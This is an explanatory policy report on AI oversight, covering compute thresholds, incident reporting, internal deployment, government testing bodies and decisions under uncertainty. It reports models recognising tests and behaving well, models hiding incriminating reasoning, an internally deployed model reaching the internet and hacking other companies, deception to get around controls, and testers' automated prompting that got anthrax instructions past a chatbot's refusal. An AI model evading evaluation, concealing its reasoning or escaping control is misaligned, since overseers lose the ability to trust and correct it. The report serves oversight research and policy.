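Some models can recognise a test, which also makes a clean result less informative. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. If a test catches 90% of such models and never fails a safe one, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If half of the misbehaving models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 45% of all misbehaving models, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6%. A failed test still shows that the model would misbehave, because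 safe models never fail it.

Evaluators can look for such awareness in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. This text is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model will do, since a model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the written reasoning, because such training would push models to conceal their intentions. It also found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would probably detect something worse. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less. Evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model behaved better or was better at hiding its misbehaviour, and ordinary pre-release tests do not provide that access.

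### Compute thresholds

Regulators need a way to decide which models deserve attention before anyone has tested them. The EU and California both use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters, or weights, times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations, or about a month on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

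Compute became the usual proxy because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points to detailed scaling laws Google published in 2022, which related capability to compute, data and model design. Compute also has practical advantages. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs officials who review its definitions to favour ones that are simple, that a company can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A developer can plan its compute budget before training, when the model's test scores are still unknown.

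In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to match the most capable models and therefore to pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer can argue that its model is less capable or poses no such risk for other reasons, and the Commission decides. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold, or after they learn that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends, earlier than most other information about a model.

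California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers don't have to notify the state when they begin or finish a large training run.

Efficiency gains weaken both thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a developer that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need an eighth as many three years later, and could build an equally capable model without sending any notice. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, less remarkable models pass the thresholds. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

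Bertuzzi (2025) recounts in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The threshold is "currently under review", according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Raising it would spare models that have fallen behind the frontier, but it would also miss more of the efficient and dangerous ones.

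Both thresholds also leave out computation at run time. Suppose a model finds a way into a network on one attempt in ten and can detect when it has succeeded. Twenty independent attempts would raise its chance of getting in to 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%, with the same training compute. A regulator who knew only the size of the training run could not tell whether the model was making one attempt or twenty.

The EU can partly remedy this because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But somebody must first notice what the model can do, and compute reports are useful because they don't require this. California's officials have no such power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the Legislature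 adopts them.

### Incident reports

Once a model is in use, the EU and California require its developer to report some of what goes wrong, but their rules differ on what to report and how soon.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No notice |
| Release | Technical documentation for the AI Office on request | Public transparency report no later than release |
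| Serious incident | Report to the AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay" | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline in the Commission's FAQ | Report to a suitable authority within 24 hours |
| Internal use | Duties depend on what the model does and where | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |

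On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce developers' duties for advanced models. For the year before that, its AI Office had been receiving information from developers and discussing with them how to assess and reduce risks.

California's deadlines are clear, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only category that can apply before any harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

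A thief could therefore copy a leading model's weights without triggering a report, so long as no such harm followed. IFP also concludes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which an internally deployed model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Deception arguably brought the incident under the California law, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the deception had materially raised the risk.

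The public sees even less than the state does. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The office may pass individual reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's survey had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Near misses can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone, but California's definition of an incident leaves most of them out.

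### Internal deployment

Outsiders know least about what developers do with their strongest models before release. Companies already use new models to write code, run experiments and build training material for the next generation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, cites a participant from a leading developer who said he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built alone. In the workshop's most worrying scenario, AI research speeds up greatly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act outside it.

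California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report. Large developers must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but a late amendment removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis.

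The EU's position is less clear. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. Using a model for research on the next one might fit neither description. Toner and colleagues warn that internal deployment outside the EU may be beyond the Act's reach, and most leading developers work in the United States or China. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could end up deciding the question.

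Nearly all the figures on automated research come from the developers. IFP cites an Anthropic project in which the company's models improved performance on an open safety problem by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic chose the problem. Anthropic's benchmarks also suggest that capability is improving faster with its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research organisation, showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Both results could be right if the benchmarks measure different abilities, or if gains inside the company have yet to reach public models, but outsiders can't check the second possibility.

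Better indicators include the size of the tasks researchers hand to AI and how often people review the work, both of which Toner and colleagues suggest tracking. The share of experimental compute used for AI-designed experiments would show how far managers trust AI's judgement. Data on the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one would be easier to collect. Hiring figures look convenient but may come too late, because a company can keep employing researchers long after it stops relying on them.

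Even good data might not settle whether automation will accelerate AI progress. Some workshop participants expected it to, while others expected it to run into tasks that only people could do. Rapid automation of coding is compatible with both views. Companies also have reasons to publish selectively, since some figures would help competitors and others would help attract investors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) accepts that transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards is not enough and that the public needs to understand how AI drives research inside developers. But OpenAI published it voluntarily and decided what went into it.

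### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company would rather keep private. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing a covered employee who reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because, as Toner and colleagues point out, most whistleblower protections centre on illegal conduct, and much risky AI development is legal.

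If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without it. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

However, the new protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team may be the first to see that AI has taken over most of the research, yet have no such responsibility. Ordinary California law protects that engineer for reporting a crime or other legal violation, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The Legislature's late amendments also removed contractors from the new protection, and SB 53's new provisions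 do not protect someone who goes to a journalist.

Insiders can also speak collectively without revealing anything confidential. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. IFP notes that the letter did not specifically justify its claims, including that companies were close to fully automating AI research. Outsiders can infer from the number of signatures that concern is widespread inside the companies, but they can't tell from the letter what the signatories have seen.

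### Open sources

Outsiders can do some monitoring without a developer's permission. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts on whether public information could reveal AI systems operating outside human control, and they list 12 kinds of trace. Conversations that users post online are among the easiest to collect. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has used them to document hundreds of cases of worrying AI behaviour. Investigators can also look at public code repositories, procurement records and the technical records that show who hosts an internet service.

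Problems are often visible in a system's output. The experts suggested looking for systems that do far more than a task requires or use very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. Activity at all hours is weaker evidence because it is easy to imitate.

Bollinger and colleagues are most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the strongest models. An AI agent that escaped its operators might still need one of these services for every step of its reasoning. They claim outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but acknowledge that the cloud companies and sellers of model access are the ones who can see it. They rate the feasibility of this method as only medium, and that of detecting a system that copies itself across servers as low without a regulator's access to data.

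Their methods have not been tested on a confirmed case of loss of control. They describe open sources as a complement to closed ones and say that open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Public traces also come mainly from released products. Outsiders can learn from a shared conversation that a public model deceives its users, but not how an unreleased model behaves in its developer's research department. A system that runs entirely on local machines also leaves much less for outsiders to find.

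### Proposals for more disclosure

IFP wants developers to publish information of five kinds:

- general measures of AI capability and what drives it
- measures of how well models do the tasks involved in AI research
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how companies manage the resulting risks, and what incidents occur
- the specifications that describe how a model should behave

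The think tank would make only the last two compulsory, along with stronger protection for whistleblowers. For the rest, it would rely on employees and industry bodies to revive the openness of earlier years, when OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training.

Several bills in Congress would add duties on internal use. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would extend reporting to internal models that can, unprompted, materially accelerate or automate AI research, so officials would be warned about a model's capabilities before it had hurt anyone.

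Companies object that such disclosures would expose trade secrets. IFP replies that most leading developers in the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would change little. It also argues that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity. IFP's first argument is plausible for scaling laws but weaker for the details of how a company organises its research, which Toner and colleagues think could be important to its competitive advantage. Those details would also best reveal an acceleration. Disclosing them would remain voluntary under IFP's plan, and a company with a large secret lead would have the most reason to withhold them.

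Security is a harder objection, because a description of a new training method could help a foreign rival as much as a regulator. IFP accepts that some breakthroughs should not be published, and Toner and colleagues suggest giving the government detailed information and the public a more general account. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of technology races, public news of a close contest can make both sides less careful, and giving the public less detail would also limit that danger. SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

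Reporting also takes staff time, and a badly designed requirement could reduce what officials learn. Workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that developers were willing to share information informally. A strict legal requirement might put lawyers in charge of those conversations, and a fixed list of indicators could soon be out of date. These problems are a good reason to keep the list short and easy to revise. They do less to justify relying on voluntary sharing alone, because a company can stop sharing just when its results become alarming.

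Even if reports were compulsory, developers would still be supplying the figures about themselves. IFP therefore also proposes placing staff from the Commerce Department's testing centre inside the companies. These staff could compare the reports with the research projects and internal deployments they saw, if they had the expertise to understand them.

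## Who has the expertise to judge the evidence

An official posted inside an AI developer must be able to tell an alarming experiment from a routine one, and few governments employ people who can. In the West, much of the official expertise is in the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department. None of them combines strong staff, enough money and legal power.

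### The British, European and American bodies

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 | About 145, some 35 of them on the most capable models | Less than a third of the British number |
| Yearly money | About £66 million ($88 million) | Part of the Commission's budget | $10 million |
| Pay | Up to £145,000 below senior level | Fixed EU scales | Federal pay limits |
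| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it | Voluntary agreements |
| Power over developers | None | Can order evaluations and impose fines | None |
| Influence | Developers fix flaws it finds | Largely untested, since enforcement began in August 2026 | Little in the main decisions of 2026 |

The British staff and pay figures come from a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. The budget figure comes from an opinion article in Mint, which also reported that the institute received £240 million in 2025, enough for more than three and a half years at the current rate.

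The European counts also come from the press. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people. The Swedish news article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in Dagens PS, cites an estimate of about 35 by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet and adds that the work will probably take more than 150. The whole AI Office employs fewer people than that, and rigid pay scales have slowed its hiring. A small unit also has to set priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against devoting all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines.

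Reports of the American centre's budget differ because some include one-off money. Congress's explanatory statement for the 2026 financial year, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Of this, "up to" $10 million was for the centre. Members of Congress gave the same figure in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer reports about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

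The centre's predecessor received $10 million in July 2024, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), and this is probably the loan. In FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, Representative Haley Stevens called that money a "one-time grant" and asked for regular funding instead. The centre's recurring budget is therefore at most $10 million, although it could spend about $15 million this year. The two figures explain why Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer said the British institute had almost six times as much as the American one.

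Transformer describes the American centre's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. But the centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

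The centre had little influence on the year's largest decision about a model. It appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department restricted their export, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on their technical capabilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

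The safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. But the institute cannot stop a release. In a House of Lords debate in June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that Anthropic had launched a model although the institute had found ways around its safeguards, some of which could have exposed instructions for making dangerous substances. The launch was not necessarily reckless, since a developer can repair flaws that testers report, but Anthropic had the final say on whether the repairs were good enough.

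### How testers evaluate a model

An evaluation starts with an access agreement that sets which version of the model the testers get, how long they have it, and what they may publish. The testers then decide which dangers to look for and build tests for them. This preparation can take longer than the testing. The British institute spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help.

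A model solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it, so the result sets only a lower limit on what such models can do. The result is also weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

Testing safeguards is a separate job. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the chatbot gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This method depends on the developer letting testers send many prompts. Suppose each prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others. A tester whom the developer blocks after 100 prompts would have about a 10% chance of success, compared with about 95% for one who can send 3,000.

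The testers then read the records of what the model did, since a correct final answer can hide a serious mistake along the way. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight. A tester who checks only the booking would miss anything the agent did wrong while making it. Such tests still have no standard process, even for simple tasks. Finally, the testers send their findings to the developer, which tries to fix the flaws and reports back. The British institute publishes some of its results and shares many others only with certain government agencies and companies.

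What a tester can conclude depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The public product | Checking what ordinary users can get from the model, within the developer's limits on use |
| The model before release | Finding flaws while the developer can still fix them |
| The model without safeguards | Measuring what it could do for someone who got around them |
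| Full records of its actions and reasoning | Seeing how it reached a result, including by cheating |
| Model weights and training details | Looking for hidden behaviour and for training that might have taught the model to conceal it |

The British institute had the third level for its Zero Energy test, because the OpenAI models ran without their usual safeguards. But its researchers receive no information about how developers train their leading models, so they would have trouble checking a claim like the one METR relied on, OpenAI's statement that it had not trained a model to hide incriminating reasoning.

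### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Later that month the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

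This reason has some merit. A model that can break into networks also shows where they are weak, and American officials would want to fix those weaknesses before testers in another country learned of them. But this justifies a short delay better than an open-ended one, particularly when the other country is an ally whose networks face the same attacks.

It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. The company told the British institute that only a set of US organisations had the model, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave no explanation. The institute did not lose all access, since it had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

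*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. The Indian Express quoted him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

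The institute's expertise did not change between September and October. It offered developers skilled testing at no obvious charge, but neither they nor the White House had to accept. A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale would strengthen the institute's position with companies that want British customers. The law would help less with a model sold only to American organisations, or one that the US government barred from export. The EU's power has a similar limit, because the AI Act mainly covers models that developers place on the European market.

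### Independent evaluators

Governments can also rely on testers outside the state. There is no official register of independent evaluators, but a few names recur in the documents developers publish with new models, including METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. Commercial testers often charge the developers whose models they test. In both cases the developer can usually end the work by withdrawing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have promoted outside evaluation, including by evaluators embedded in their companies, but their support doesn't give evaluators a right to continued access.

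Even competent auditors may report falsely when the companies they audit pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI evaluators could work under similar rules, but their results would be harder to spot-check than a pollution reading, which a second instrument can confirm. Two competent teams can get very different results from the same model if one is better at drawing out its abilities.

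American legislators have proposed a partial version. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have the US centre license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Transformer reports that frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. A licence could set standards of competence, but it would not make an auditor independent if the company still chose and paid it.

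### How industries capture regulators

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this partly because a rule's costs may fall on a few companies while its benefits are spread across many people. Suppose a safety rule would cost one company $100 million and be worth $2 to each of 100 million people. The rule is worth $200 million to the public, but no single person has reason to spend more than $2 defending it, while the company could rationally spend nearly $100 million to stop it.

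A regulator can be captured without bribery or bad faith. If it depends on a company for information, it may start to see the problem as the company does. Officials who hope to work in the industry may avoid offending it, and politicians who want its investment may press the regulator to be lenient. The evidence on job-seeking is mixed, though. A 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed their skill to future employers.

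Such ties are common in AI. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, the House of Commons committee chair, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by stepping out of individual decisions. ARIA doesn't test models, but its chair can learn which AI research the state plans to fund.

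### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows that oversight can go wrong even when the regulator has the power to refuse approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these employees itself, in a unit that grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had just over 40.

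The 737 MAX's new software, MCAS, pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a system for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the plane's horizontal tail about four times as far, and left it dependent on a single sensor. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the extension when they agreed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

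False sensor readings triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

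Deception explains part of this failure, but the FAA had also made itself easy to deceive. Other people at the agency knew something about the redesign, but nobody there combined what they knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House of Representatives committee later published, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work had perceived undue pressure. Congress also pushed for more delegation, expanding it with the industry's support in a law signed weeks before the Lion Air crash.

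The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation and doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Flying had also become much safer over the decades in which the agency delegated work. Congress therefore kept the system in 2020, but gave the FAA approval over who joins the company units that do the delegated work and set penalties for companies that interfere with them.

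AI governance relies on delegation even more heavily than aviation does. A developer's employees run most of the safety tests on its models, and outside officials see a selection of the results. The FAA could measure a new plane against decades of engineering standards, and it could ground a fleet. The British institute and the American centre can't do the equivalent for AI. The EU unit has more power than either, but it has fewer staff than the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit.

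### Pay, secondments and legal status

The simplest remedy is to pay more. The British institute's pay ceiling of £145,000, or about $195,000, is high for a government, but many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. If a developer offers $2 million a year, raising government pay from $195,000 to $300,000 closes only about 6% of the gap. The raise could still help attract people who want to do public work but have a family to support. Congress has already exempted US bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale so that they could compete with banks for staff.

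Higher pay also needs a larger budget. If each expert costs $300,000 including overheads, the American centre's $10 million covers 33 people and leaves nothing for computing. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee took up in June, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, while the Obernolte and Trahan draft would authorise $100 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

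Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to a government for a fixed time, can supply current knowledge faster than recruitment. Engineers from a developer know where its tests are weak, but they also expect to return to that company. The government could ban them from lobbying for a period afterwards. It could also keep them away from their own company's models, but it would then lose their help where it would be most useful. Staff from intelligence agencies have fewer commercial conflicts of interest. The British institute's former interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. But people from that background may be less inclined to publish.

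A statutory footing could mean writing a body's existing role into law or giving it new powers. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do the first for the American centre. That would make the centre harder for an administration to close and might help it recruit, but it would not oblige developers to hand over models. In Britain, the peer who complained about Anthropic wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent launches. The government still defends voluntary testing, but in August Narayan declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

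A right of access would probably help the British institute more than the other two bodies, because it already has the staff to use it. Giving the institute power to block a launch would be riskier, because developers now show it flaws in their systems partly because it can't punish them, and they might become more guarded if it could. Parliament could give the institute a right to test and let another regulator decide whether to block a release, but developers might still be guarded if they knew the findings could reach that regulator.

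Some American legislators want to move the centre out of NIST or the Commerce Department, because the department's main job is to promote economic growth. The priorities NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March include both promotion and security: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, and supporting the secure use and protection of American systems. Separating safety from promotion can help, but it does not guarantee independence from industry. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, and the agency still came to depend on Boeing.

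### Closeness to the White House

Independence from ministers also has a drawback, because decision-makers can ignore an office they seldom hear from. Two former officials told Associated Press in November that staff at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters argue that this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision supports their argument, because the people who settled it had influence with the president that the centre's testers lacked.

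In July, Britain also announced that responsibility for its institute would move to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was already advising the prime minister on AI. These ties to the prime minister probably help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them, but they have not made it especially open to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a committee chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet, and had then proposed a date when members were away.

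Critics of the American arrangement fear that officials could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the president or his allies in the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice adds that the White House increasingly treats model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force fits this pattern, since it is a group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI risks to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

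Nobody has shown that the White House changed any of the centre's findings. But outsiders could not easily tell if it had, because the centre no longer publishes them and an informal report may leave no public record. The British institute is also close to its head of government, yet it published its assessment of Mythos within six days of the model's announcement, so security experts could examine the assessment. A legal duty to publish findings within a fixed time, with redactions for security, would let the American centre advise the president privately without giving him control over what everyone else learns. The duty would have to be in statute, since the administration ended publication in June by its own decision.

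## Deciding before the evidence is complete

Even when testers publish promptly, officials usually have to act before the findings settle anything. They can still weigh a precaution's cost against the average loss it averts, which is often only part of the total. Let p be the probability of a loss L if nobody acts. A precaution that costs C and averts a share e of that loss pays when

p > C/(eL).

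Suppose that delaying a model's release until its developer improves the safeguards costs $1 billion. A large cyberattack using the model would cost $200 billion, and the delay would avert half of that loss on average. The expected saving is $100 billion times the probability of an attack, so the delay is worth its cost if that probability is above 1%. If the attack would cost ten times as much, the probability only has to be above 0.1%. If the attack would cost $200 billion but the delay would avert only 5% of the loss, the probability has to be above 10%.

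### What a test is worth

When the chance that a model would lead to an attack is exactly 1%, an official has no reason to prefer either choice, and a test can settle the decision. Suppose the test flags 80% of the models that would lead to an attack and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them along with 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 3.9% chance of being dangerous (80 of 2,060), and an unflagged one has a 0.25% chance (20 of 7,940).

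The official can now delay only the flagged models. The test flags a model 20.6% of the time, so the delay costs $0.206 billion on average. In 0.8% of cases, the model is dangerous and the test flags it. Delay then averts half of a $200 billion loss, a benefit that averages $0.8 billion across all cases. The test is therefore worth about $0.59 billion, even though 96% of its alarms are false.

The test is worth less if its result arrives late. If the delay would avert only 20% of the loss by then, the value of the test drops to $0.11 billion. If the delay would avert only 10%, the test is worth nothing, because even a 3.9% chance of attack would no longer justify the delay.

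### When nobody agrees on the probability

All of this assumes that the official has a defensible starting estimate. The same test could be given to officials with different starting estimates.

| Starting estimate | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.03% | Nothing: the official never delays the model |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.25% | $0.59 billion |
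| 5% | 17% | 1.3% | Nothing: the official always delays it |

The test helps only someone whose initial estimate is between about 0.25% and 3.9%. More testing could bring the other two officials to agreement, since two independent positive results would raise the sceptic's estimate to 1.6% and two negative ones would lower the worried official's to 0.3%. But two tests of the same AI model are seldom independent, because a model that detects one test may well detect the other. The officials can also dispute the 80% and 20% figures, because nobody has a set of catastrophic models to check them against.

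Mengesha describes two ways in which planning around a forecast goes wrong under deep uncertainty. Either the parties can't agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they agree on a forecast and their plan fails when events depart from it.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for disputes over forecasts. The method starts with proposed policies instead of a forecast. Analysts calculate how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails, revise the policy to cope with them, and run the calculation again.

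This miniature version uses three futures and invented costs, in billions of dollars. A policy's regret is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest policy in the same future.

| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for more evidence | 0 | 20 | 100 | 65 |
| Strict licensing now | 30 | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| Monitor, with licensing ready to switch on | 3 | 12 | 45 | 10 |

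Monitoring is the cheapest policy only if progress continues at its current pace, but it never costs more than $10 billion above the best alternative. It is most vulnerable in the last future, where its cost depends on officials switching on the licensing in time. If they acted so slowly that this cost rose from $45 billion to more than $65 billion, strict licensing now would have the smaller maximum regret. A government that knows it is slow therefore has a reason to act earlier than a quick one would.

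With this method, people don't have to agree on probabilities, but they still have to agree on which futures belong in the table. If someone adds a future in which an unlicensed model causes $10 trillion of damage, that column will almost entirely determine the result. People who consider such a future absurd will object to including it for the same reasons they objected to the probability.

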